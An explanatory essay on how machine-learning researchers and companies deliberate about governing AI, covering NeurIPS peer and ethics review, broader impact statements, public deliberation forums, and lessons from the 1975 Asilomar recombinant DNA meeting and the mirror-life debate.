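# How machine-learning researchers deliberate about governing AI, and why they have not agreed on mechanisms

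## What does it mean for a research community to deliberate about governing AI?

Machine learning is a branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all current AI systems are built this way. Governments make laws about these systems, and companies set policies for them. Some machine-learning researchers argue that their field should also publicly debate which measures to adopt against the risks of AI, and then apply those measures to its own work. Others doubt that a scientific field is the right body to do this, or that its members could ever agree.

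### The community and its conferences

The machine-learning community consists of the researchers who publish at, review for and attend the field's main conferences. It has no membership roll, so author counts are the best guide to its size. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers from 76,159 authors, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Some of these authors work in universities and others in companies, but companies also have influence beyond authorship. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) points to the large industry presence at the biggest conference, the make-up of its leadership and its heavy dependence on industry money.

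Machine-learning researchers publish their important papers mainly at yearly conferences, rather than in journals as most sciences do. The conferences publish the papers that their reviewers accept. The three major ones are ICML, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which is the largest. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026), a guide to the conference for the cloud-computing company Nebius, reports that about 600 scientists came to the first NeurIPS, in Denver in 1987, and that its proceedings held 90 papers. It gives the fortieth, in December 2026, 7,896 papers in the main track and about 35,000 attendees across Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. In-person attendance in 2024 was a little over 16,000, according to Bommasani. Submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change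 the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026).

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September as the date for telling authors the outcome, between four and five months later. In between, other researchers judge the work through peer review, which NeurIPS (2026) describes in its main-track handbook. Authors upload the paper, without their names, to OpenReview, a website that handles submissions and reviews. Reviewers, usually about three, write comments and give an overall score from 1 to 6. Authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. Authors can answer the reviews before the decision. An area chair runs the discussion and recommends whether to accept the paper. Senior area chairs each oversee about ten area chairs, and the programme chairs oversee the whole process. Afterwards, OpenReview publishes the reviews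 and discussion of every accepted paper without the reviewers' names. Authors whose papers are rejected can choose to make theirs public too.

The 2025 NeurIPS conference listed 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). It accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.5%, a rate similar to earlier years according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). For 2026, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate about 92,000 full reviews, which would take 184,000 hours of expert time at two hours each. The decisions are also often inconsistent. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of papers to two separate committees, and each time the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. Asking reviewers to weigh social harm as well would add work to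 a process that is already stretched and not very reliable at selecting papers.

### Deliberation, forums, norms, mechanisms and consensus

Deliberation is an exchange of reasons among people who may change their minds. Peer review is a small example. After authors reply to their reviews, NeurIPS asks reviewers to keep an open mind and to revise the review if the reply has changed their view, or otherwise to acknowledge that they have read and considered it. Averaging the scores would be closer to a vote. Lobbying and collecting signatures also differ from deliberation, because the people who do them usually want to change others' minds and do not expect to change their own. The working groups of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, deliberate on a much larger scale, and they reach consensus by reasoned agreement rather than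 by voting, as Bommasani describes.

A forum is any setting for deliberation, whether permanent or one-time. A typical forum is a workshop, a smaller meeting on a single subject within the main conference. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026), and one of its 2024 workshops was about machine learning that governments could regulate. Some conferences also have a track for position papers, which argue for a view about what the field should do or believe instead of reporting a new method or result. ICML's position paper track received 743 submissions in 2026, about 3% of the conference's total.

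A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people uphold mainly by approving of those who meet it and disapproving of those who do not. One example is publishing the code behind a paper, which NeurIPS strongly encourages but does not generally require for acceptance.

A mechanism is a specific arrangement for putting a governance aim into effect. It must set out who acts, what triggers their action and what they may then do. Ethics review at NeurIPS is one example. A reviewer or area chair who suspects a breach of the conference's code of ethics flags the paper. Ethics reviewers then write comments, the authors may respond, and the ordinary reviewers take the comments into account. The ethics reviewers cannot reject the paper, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can, whatever its scientific quality. Government mechanisms include licensing, under which a company needs permission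 before it may train or sell a system, and compute thresholds, which are rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

Consensus is general agreement among the people concerned, and it need not be unanimous. Doctors reached a consensus that smoking causes lung cancer even though a few disagreed. For a consensus to be scientific, Bommasani also requires that experts in the field generally agree and that their agreement rest on rigorous evidence built up over time.

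### Agreement on what?

A report that AI researchers "agree" can mean at least three things. They may agree that a risk exists, that somebody should do something about it, or that a particular mechanism should be used. Researchers can agree on the first without agreeing on the others, just as doctors who agreed that smoking was harmful could still disagree about whether to tax cigarettes, ban advertisements or leave smokers alone.

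Suppose a team builds a program that finds security holes in other people's software. Most of its colleagues might accept that criminals could use the program. Some of those would still oppose any restriction, because defenders need the tool too, or because they think the police should handle the problem. Those who want action would propose different measures, such as keeping the code private, warning the software's makers before publishing it, requiring ethics review at the conference, or requiring a government licence. All of these people could truthfully sign a statement that the risk is serious, and most could sign another calling for action, but their signatures wouldn't show which measures they would accept.

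In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) use a case from computer networking to suggest that a community's ethical oversight can lose force when the community has not yet agreed on the relevant norms. In 2015, the programme committee of SIGCOMM, a networking conference, considered a paper on internet censorship. The researchers had used the web browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test which sites those people could reach. After long debates, the committee published the paper with a statement at the top that flagged the ethical controversy. Its members evidently saw a problem, but their field had no settled rule for such a case, so they improvised.

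### Governance from within

The committee's statement was an example of community-based governance, in which a research community devises and applies measures to influence its own research for the benefit of society. Prunkl and colleagues also call this "governance from within", a phrase they take from a 2006 article by Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham.

Under community-based governance, researchers write rules for researchers, and someone who breaks one risks a rejected paper or a damaged reputation. Legislatures and regulators make law, which binds people whether or not they accept it and which courts can enforce, for example with fines. Company policy binds a company's own staff, and its managers can rewrite it. In a public consultation, a government or agency invites comments from anyone with an interest and then makes the decision itself.

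In practice, the boundary between community deliberation and law is unclear. NeurIPS's 2026 handbook linked to a United States government sanctions tool that covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and researchers who feared exclusion objected. The organisers corrected the link and apologised on the *2026 Conference* page, blaming a miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and its lawyers. They thanked the community for raising the issue and described NeurIPS as "a community-driven event, created by and for the community". The quick correction gives that description some support, but the foundation must still comply with American sanctions law, whatever attendees think of it.

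### What a research community can use

A research community has no police, but it controls several things that researchers want or need, most obviously the acceptance of papers. Researchers build careers on publications at the main conferences, and the people who run those conferences can reject a paper or later revoke its published status. NeurIPS, for instance, does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. But this control comes late, because the research is finished by the time a paper reaches a conference. By contrast, as Prunkl and colleagues point out, university ethics boards examine studies on human subjects before they begin, and some funders ask about social effects in the grant application.

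Conferences also choose what reviewers look for. NeurIPS reviewers rate a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality, and they may give the two highest overall scores only to papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations. Authors must complete a checklist that covers reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject, so the checklist serves more as a prompt to authors than as a barrier. NeurIPS also asks reviewers to credit authors for being open about the limits of their work and its possible harms.

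Prizes are a gentler version of the same idea. Prunkl and colleagues suggest awards for careful discussion of a paper's social effects, similar to existing best-paper awards. They also suggest that authors cite good discussions of this kind, because researchers care a great deal about how often they are cited.

Machine-learning researchers train and compare their systems on shared datasets, so the people who build, recommend or retire a dataset influence what everyone else studies. NeurIPS tells authors to stop using datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them, and publishes a list of known examples.

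Reputation works partly through formal penalties. NeurIPS, for example, can report an offender to other conferences and to the offender's home institution. But reputation probably works more often through plain disapproval. In 2014 the journal PNAS published an experiment on whether emotions spread among Facebook users. According to Prunkl and colleagues, pressure from the research community led the journal to attach an editorial expression of concern.

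Researchers can also choose where to work. A person with the skills to train a large model can decline a job, leave one, or stay and object, all without a committee's approval. These choices affect AI companies directly, while conference rules mostly do not, because a company can build and sell a model without submitting a paper for peer review.

Machine-learning researchers thus have places to argue and some means of acting on what they decide. In 2020 NeurIPS used one of those means when it required papers to include a broader impact statement, a section on the possible social consequences of the research, good and bad. The reaction was mixed. Prunkl and colleagues wrote in 2021 that few people contested the need to address the ethical and societal challenges of AI, but that there was "little consensus on the right approach", or on what individual researchers and conferences were responsible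 for. They based this on discussions on social media and in other venues, not on a survey, and it concerned a single requirement at one conference. Still, the requirement asked for only a few paragraphs and came from the field's own organisers, so it should have been easy to agree on. Why would people who believe that AI poses real problems and that somebody should address them find it so hard to agree on how?

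## Why do some researchers say their own community should deliberate?

Prunkl and colleagues saw the mixed reaction to the 2020 requirement as a reason for more public debate. They argued that if researchers disagree about what they owe society, and nobody yet knows which measures work, the field should try some, publish data on the results and openly discuss whether to keep those measures. Their argument builds on an earlier proposal that would have made every peer reviewer ask about social harm.

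### The proposal to change peer review

*It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), first posted as a blog in March 2018, argues that computer scientists fill their papers and grant applications with expected benefits and almost never mention harms. It compares them to doctors who write about what a treatment cures and ignore its side effects. It calls on peer reviewers to require authors to rigorously consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". In many fields, a reviewer could start doing this with the next paper they review, without waiting for a committee.

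One of their examples is a grant application for robots that care for older people at home. The applicants would normally stress lower costs and less repetitive work. Under the proposal, they would also have to discuss the jobs at stake in a sector that employed over a million people in the United States. They would then have to argue that the project does more good than harm, or say what further research or policy would make that true. As a lenient first test, Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors should address any relevant harm the press has reported on widely.

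They thought conferences should still publish papers that do more harm than good, but that researchers who keep choosing harmful projects should find it harder to get jobs, tenure and promotion, as plagiarists do. They were stricter about grants because they thought taxpayers should not have to pay for research that will hurt them.

Many authors would object that they cannot predict how others will use their work. Hecht and colleagues replied that authors already make uncertain predictions whenever they promise benefits. That is a good answer to someone who promises benefits and refuses to discuss harms, but not to a theorist who promises neither. Hecht and colleagues also expected authors and reviewers to disagree about what counts as a harm, but said that authors mostly need only list the effects, whether or not the reviewer agrees that they are bad. This reply is less convincing, because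 in the same text they expected reviewers to reject many papers for misrepresenting their broader impacts, and someone would still have to decide whether an account was fair.

### Trying measures and debating the results

Writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Prunkl and colleagues were more cautious about whether such a rule would work. They argued that the researchers who develop a technique know its details and its field, so they are well placed to anticipate some of its applications and to spot technical limits and ways those applications could fail.

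Law tends to lag well behind disruptive inventions. If researchers describe likely problems while a technique is still in the laboratory, they have more time to look for a technical fix or change direction, governments have more time to prepare rules, and the public can pressure companies before a product is widely used.

But nobody had established how to write or judge such descriptions. Even university ethics boards, whose task is narrower, vary a lot in their decisions. Prunkl and colleagues also describe a British experiment in which nanoscientists applying for grants had to list the possible environmental, health and social effects of their projects. Very few applicants addressed environmental effects, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they had no guidance on assessing impacts and felt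 "out of their depth".

Prunkl and colleagues concluded that the community should learn from the NeurIPS requirement, and that conferences should keep it only if debate showed that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is reasonable, but the lack of an established method could also justify starting more slowly. A conference could test impact statements with a few hundred volunteers before requiring them from everyone.

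They made three proposals for the debate itself:

- **Forums.** Conference organisers should collect feedback from participants, publish their own evaluation of the requirement, and reason in public about its value, its faults and its future.
- **Relevant data.** Organisers or independent researchers should measure the quality of the statements, check whether authors' employers seem to influence what they mention, and find out what the community thinks of the requirement.
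- **Lower costs for candour.** Researchers and their employers may fear a legal or political backlash if they point out a risk, so the community should look for ways to reduce that danger.

A conference could start doing the first two within a year. For the third, Prunkl and colleagues gave no method and left the details to further discussion with the people involved.

In *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues (2022), a group from universities, companies and non-profit organisations, wanted conferences and journals to coordinate on ethics review, because the field learns little from isolated experiments at a few conferences. NeurIPS, which mostly publishes methods and theory, had begun ethics review, while the top computer-vision conferences, whose papers are closer to practical use, had not. They asked for more studies of how researchers respond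 to ethics review, more experiments with different kinds of review, and regular meetings where organisers and editors could share experience with funders, lawyers, social scientists, policymakers and public-interest advocates. They thought conferences might find it easier to begin with voluntary schemes, which give authors less reason to game the process.

They also pointed to Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which happens earlier than conference review. It requires AI researchers who apply for funding to identify risks to society and explain how they will design their research to reduce them.

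### Pooling what researchers know

Several claims support this case for deliberation, and some are stronger than others. One is that each researcher knows something about how AI works and fails, and an open debate would bring that knowledge together.

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) place machine-learning researchers in the tradition of "epistemic communities", political scientists' term for networks of experts whose recognised knowledge gives them influence over policy. Such networks helped develop norms for managing nuclear weapons and chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, and Zhang and colleagues expect AI researchers to play a similar key role.

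AI researchers only partly fit the description of an epistemic community. In the standard account, which the political scientist Peter Haas set out in 1992, members have expertise and also share a policy aim and beliefs about what causes the problem. AI researchers have the expertise but not the shared aim or beliefs. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists some of the basic questions that divide people who work on AI risk, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether companies gain from drawing attention to the risk of human extinction, and whether openly released models will be a significant danger. Debate could still be useful by showing where researchers disagree, which Prunkl and colleagues counted among the benefits of impact statements.

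Some evidence suggests that technical people can reach agreement by arguing over exact wording. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. Any employee can comment on it or propose changes, and dozens have written parts of it. OpenAI reports in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that "real consensus is often possible", especially when staff write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. But these people share an employer and have to finish a document, while the tens of thousands of people who write conference papers are under no such pressure to agree.

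A common objection is that machine-learning researchers have no training in social impacts. Prunkl and colleagues noted that computer scientists might think it inappropriate to ask ethicists whether a computer could feasibly calculate some measure of fairness, and that asking computer scientists to assess social consequences may be just as unreasonable. Hecht and colleagues answered the objection with the example of the comedian Kumail Nanjiani, who had visited technology companies and complained that they gave no thought to the harm their inventions could do. They wrote that "if Kumail Nanjiani can do this, so can we". This argument works for obvious harms, such as the threat that driverless vehicles pose to drivers' jobs, but it weakens the case for asking researchers in particular, because people without their expertise can foresee those harms too.

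Prunkl and colleagues suggested training, workshops and a pool of ethics experts whom authors could consult. Their British example supports this, because the nanoscientists who dealt with larger effects had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects. Machine-learning researchers probably have special knowledge of what a technique can do and how it fails, but they need help working out its consequences for society, which they would not get by debating only among themselves.

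Pooling knowledge also depends on people saying what they know, and employers can discourage them. Prunkl and colleagues expected company researchers in particular to feel pressure to write about minor risks and leave out any that could reduce sales or create legal liability. A survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests how strong the reluctance to speak out may be. In September and October 2019 they contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 answered at least some questions. Of those asked about other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 58% were strongly opposed. Yet only 25% said they would speak out to the media or online if their own organisation decided to do such work, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to. The situation was hypothetical, and fewer might do these things in practice.

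The proposal to make candour less risky for researchers responds to this objection, but it is the least developed of the three. For example, a conference could let authors report risks confidentially to its ethics reviewers. That would protect the authors, but the public and other researchers would not learn of the risk, and the purpose was to warn them early.

### Keeping rules that one helped to make

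Some also argue that researchers will follow a rule more willingly if they helped make it. Srikumar and colleagues say that ethical codes in science have proved insufficient without community-wide norms and discussion. Prunkl and colleagues warn that researchers may increasingly resist an ethics procedure if they think bias or politics drives its decisions. Both points are plausible, but neither group compared researchers who had helped make a rule with researchers who had not.

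The 2019 survey suggests that many researchers would accept some restraint. Zhang and colleagues found that 59% supported "pre-publication review" for work with some chance of harmful effects. While 84% thought authors must always publish a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. These views are compatible with a rule that restricts the release of models but not descriptions of methods. Researchers may still find it harder to accept a delay to their own papers than to support review in general.

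Critics also expect authors to meet the requirement without changing what they do. Prunkl and colleagues feared that a separate ethics section would become a formality at the end of a project. They noted that UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, had dropped its "Pathways to Impact" section because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project. Hecht and colleagues replied that even boilerplate is better than silence about harm. But empty statements take time to write, and Prunkl and colleagues pointed out that they can give readers a false sense of security. Srikumar and colleagues proposed surveying authors and reviewers on the question and publishing the results.

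Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper on military uses of AI, that institutions use ethics discussions as a substitute for changing their decisions. They want a formal veto over the transfer or deployment of research, and more data would not satisfy them. The veto would not cover what researchers study or publish. Universities could create veto committees, funders could make grants conditional on enforceable safeguards, and conferences could enforce conditions on use. A veto would apply only when a case met criteria set in advance, such as a credible military use, and it could be appealed.

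Sahoo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small mathematical model. Each institution chooses a level of restraint *r*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete restraint, and receives this payoff:

β(1 − *r*)*r̄* + γ*r* − κ*r*²

Here *r̄* is the average restraint of the institution's competitors. The first term is the advantage the institution gets from unrestrained work, which is larger when its competitors hold back. The second is the credit it earns for behaving ethically, and the third is what it loses through restraint. If every institution makes its best choice and all choose the same level of restraint, that level is γ/(β + 2κ). With the paper's default values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3, κ = 0.6), it is 0.15.

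If open debate made colleagues value restraint enough to double the credit for it, restraint in the model would rise to 0.30, still far from complete. The numbers are illustrative, and Sahoo and colleagues assume that a veto produces whatever restraint it requires, so the model is not evidence that vetoes work. It does show a weakness in the claim about compliance, because even if helping to write a rule makes a researcher want to keep it, competitors who ignore the rule still gain an advantage.

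### Who gets a say

People also defend deliberation on grounds of legitimacy, because a rule is easier to justify to those it affects if they had a say in it. A debate among authors does much to justify a rule about what authors must put in their papers. But many people affected by AI will never write a machine-learning paper. A job applicant screened out by a program had no part in any conference debate, even if the program's designers followed every resulting rule.

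Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to rate, from 0 to 3, how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations received the highest ratings, averaging above 2, so researchers might well accept rules from a scientific body. These ratings are weak evidence of whether anyone else would, and the American public's trust in institutions differed from the researchers' in several respects.

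The industry's role makes the problem worse. Prunkl and colleagues cite the concern that corporations have an incentive to steer ethics discussions away from anything that would seriously challenge how they operate. Even the 2022 call for coordination had authors from OpenAI and Meta.

Supporters answer that self-governance is meant to complement regulation, which is how Prunkl and colleagues present it. Hecht and colleagues went further and predicted that researchers who had to write about harms would give more public support to government policies against those harms. This prediction can be tested. If years of debate left researchers no more willing to back laws that cost their employers money, critics would have good reason to call the debate a substitute for regulation. The data that Prunkl and colleagues wanted on employers' influence would also help in judging whether the critics are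 right.

The objection that the affected public is absent is harder to answer. Bristow and colleagues report, without endorsing it, AI ethics researchers' complaint that colleagues who work on extinction risk are mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, and are poorly equipped to speak for everyone else. Srikumar and colleagues call the inclusion of people who face harm "a prerequisite" for responsible research, and propose inviting a wider range of people to the discussion. Sahoo and colleagues think an invitation is not enough. They want civil rights advocates and members of surveilled communities to sit on the committees that govern surveillance systems, with as much power as the technical experts.

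### Asking the public directly

The main alternative to deliberation among researchers is deliberation by the public, which may be better if legitimacy matters most. The premise of public deliberation, according to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, is that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss its contents and learn the reasons for it. Since 2023, several AI companies have paid for or joined such exercises.

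Meta's Community Forums come closest to representing the general public. Meta works with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and polling firms to recruit a representative sample in each country, and helps participants who need internet access or childcare. Participants read briefing materials, talk in groups of eight to ten on a platform with an AI moderator, and question a panel of experts. They answer the same survey before and after, so the organisers can see whose opinions changed.

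In October 2023 Meta asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States which principles should guide how chatbots deal with users. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported some substantial changes of opinion, and participants in every country rated the event at 8 out of 10 or higher. According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the results guided how it notifies users about AI, what its chatbots remember, and its choice of a more neutral default style. Meta is the only source for these effects, and it does not say which decisions would have been different without the forum. Participants also overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use people's past conversations as long as users know about it, a finding that suits a company that wants to offer personalised products.

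In November 2025, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere joined Meta and Stanford in asking 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks and wary of complex medical or financial ones, though they became more open to these if the user had to give final approval. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, reports these findings but does not mention any product that the six companies changed because of them.

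OpenAI began by funding outside teams to develop and test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. In 2023 it chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some teams found people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that most struggled to reach people with poor internet access. Many found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. One team, Collective Dialogues, looked for guidelines that people across the political spectrum would support. With American participants, every guideline it produced, including those on vaccine information, had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to turn shared worries into specific rules, although the method was designed to select proposals with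 broad support. Each session also included a few people who thought it wrong to limit which questions an AI assistant could answer, and a majority vote overruled them.

OpenAI then set up its own team to use public input. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, who each ranked four possible answers to each of a series of difficult prompts and explained their rankings. They agreed about 80% of the time with an AI model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it read the rules, so the figure may overstate agreement with the written text. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

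OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes to the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The participants had also worked alone, without hearing each other's reasons, so the process was closer to a survey than to deliberation.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, started the Alignment Assemblies in February 2023 to let the public help define what a good AI system is. According to the project's *Alignment Assemblies*, the first pilot drew on people from the White House's Summit for Democracy and asked what policymakers thought generative AI would do to democracy, so its participants were not representative of the general public. Later partners included OpenAI, Taiwan's digital ministry and the AI company Anthropic. The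 project and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the answers. This is a more direct effect than Meta or OpenAI has described, although the model was for research and was not a product.

These exercises reach people a conference never would, and some of them give participants the time and information to change their minds. Their organisers mostly asked how products should behave, which ordinary users can judge well. Users are much less likely to know that an unpublished method has a dangerous flaw, so public deliberation cannot replace the early warnings that Prunkl and colleagues hoped to get from researchers. It has a stronger claim to legitimacy than a debate among researchers, but a limited one, because the companies usually choose the questions and always keep the final decision. At OpenAI, staff from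 several departments approve changes to the Model Spec, and the company has said that it is less likely to adopt public proposals that would change higher-authority rules. Even when Meta used another forum in November 2025 to ask 550 people in India and the United States who should decide the rules for wearable devices, it had chosen the question and was free to ignore the answer.

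## What happened when scientists tried to set limits on their own work?

Scientists who agree to limit their research can easily hold themselves to those limits, but they have no obvious power over a colleague who disagrees. Molecular biologists solved this problem in the 1970s, at least in the United States, and people who propose rules for AI still cite their solution as a model.

### Recombinant DNA

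In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They mostly used *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was working with DNA from a virus that can cause tumours. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague worried that tumour genes might get into the bacteria and put laboratory workers at risk. Berg could not be sure his staff were safe, so he held off on putting the virus DNA into bacteria.

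In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a one-page letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that bacteria could copy. The pause would last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The eleven signatories also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency that funds medical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they had little data and were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated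 risk".

Two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* the year before, so the pause restricted their own research. Many other scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine, they all observed the pause.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The organisers invited people who did this research or planned to, along with experts on its hazards. Of the 155 participants, 51 came from institutions outside the United States and 21 were journalists. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that small groups of experts had prepared proposals in advance. In their free time, some participants designed weakened bacteria that would be safer to work with. The organisers drafted a statement at the end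 of the third day, and in the final session the participants debated each section, amended it and voted by a show of hands. Nearly everyone accepted that each experiment must include adequate containment.

The published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), set out the central rule that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It described four levels of risk. For minimal risk, ordinary precautions such as laboratory coats and a ban on eating were enough. High-risk work needed airlocks, exit showers, treated exhaust air and bacteria shown to grow only in the laboratory. Some experiments still had to wait, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The participants expected their first estimates of risk to be partly intuitive, so they wanted standards that started strict and were revised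 as evidence came in.

They did not agree on how to make anyone comply. The draft statement had a section on compliance, but the participants never discussed it and the organisers left it out of the final version. In July 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that gave each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, for example, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none.

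Deliberation did produce a mechanism here that could change. Within a few years, researchers concluded that the dangers were minimal. Berg (1995) wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments in twenty years without any documented hazard to public health. This record is good evidence that the guidelines let research continue, but weak evidence that they prevented harm, because there may have been little harm to prevent.

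### Who was missing from Asilomar

The organisers restricted attendance to encourage frank discussion, but critics think this did more harm than good. *CRISPR Democracy*, a gene-editing essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the participants reduced a large public question to the risk they knew best, the escape of a dangerous organism from a laboratory. They hardly considered ecology and did not discuss patents, farmers or the deliberate release of modified organisms. Nobody came from the developing world. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

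The essay's further claim that the organisers explicitly excluded ethics from the agenda seems too strong, since their own report lists "ethical and legal concerns" as one of five subject areas. But the essay is right that the arguments the participants skipped came up later. When companies began selling genetically modified crops, there were boycotts, import restrictions and a World Trade Organization case. Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of science policy, similarly points out in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* that countries in the Global South saw the problems differently and developed their own ways of governing the technology.

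A narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, because 155 people are more likely to agree on containment measures such as airlocks than on who should own a gene. The critics' objection therefore applies to any research community that hopes to copy Asilomar, since it may reach agreement on a mechanism by leaving out the questions that other people care about most.

In 2025 about 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar again to discuss biotechnology, and this time the organisers invited artists, social scientists and indigenous organisations. The participants produced 27 "entreaties", defined as humble but urgent requests for engagement. An entreaty needed only 30 named authors or endorsers to be published, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) explains the difference between the meetings with speech act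 theory, the study of what people do by speaking. The scientists in 1975 made a promise that the NIH could turn into a rule, but the participants in 2025 mostly asked other people to act, so regulators had no promise to adopt.

The contrast is useful, but it overstates how much the wording mattered. In the 1974 letter, the biologists also made a specific request to the director of the NIH, and the NIH acted on it. The agency was already involved and had the power to do what they asked. Part of it also helped pay for the 1975 conference.

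### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but known life uses only one form of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the reversed forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that the natural predators of bacteria might not recognise it. Some of the scientists had earlier worked towards creating mirror life.

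They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe. According to slides published by the National Academies, they also proposed that research on mirror molecules for medicine should continue, and that governments and scientists should consider rules for the technologies that lead towards a mirror cell. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington does not accept the warning. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he argues that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and would not survive well.

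Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and that experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years. The World Health Organization sounds more worried in its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), which states that scientists "have begun early work towards creating mirror bacteria". The two accounts may differ mainly in what counts as work towards a mirror organism. Laboratories have already built enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and researchers can have good medical reasons for making such parts.

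This is also why the scientists have found it hard to turn their agreement into a rule. Most of them oppose creating the finished organism, but they have to decide at which useful step towards it to stop. Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation GESDA, argued at a 2026 panel for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping global frameworks (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that the United States should commit clearly to not making mirror life, work with China on shared restraint, and start on laws and treaties now because they take so long. They reject the 1975 method, in which scientists began with strict rules and adjusted them with experience, because containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment.

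For now, the main barrier is that scientists cannot yet build a mirror cell, as Ireland explains. Several American funders have also confirmed that they will not pay for research to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Such refusals can matter because the field is small. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million for mirror cells in 2019. But an American funder cannot stop a laboratory that gets its money elsewhere, and no binding international rule exists.

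### Encore

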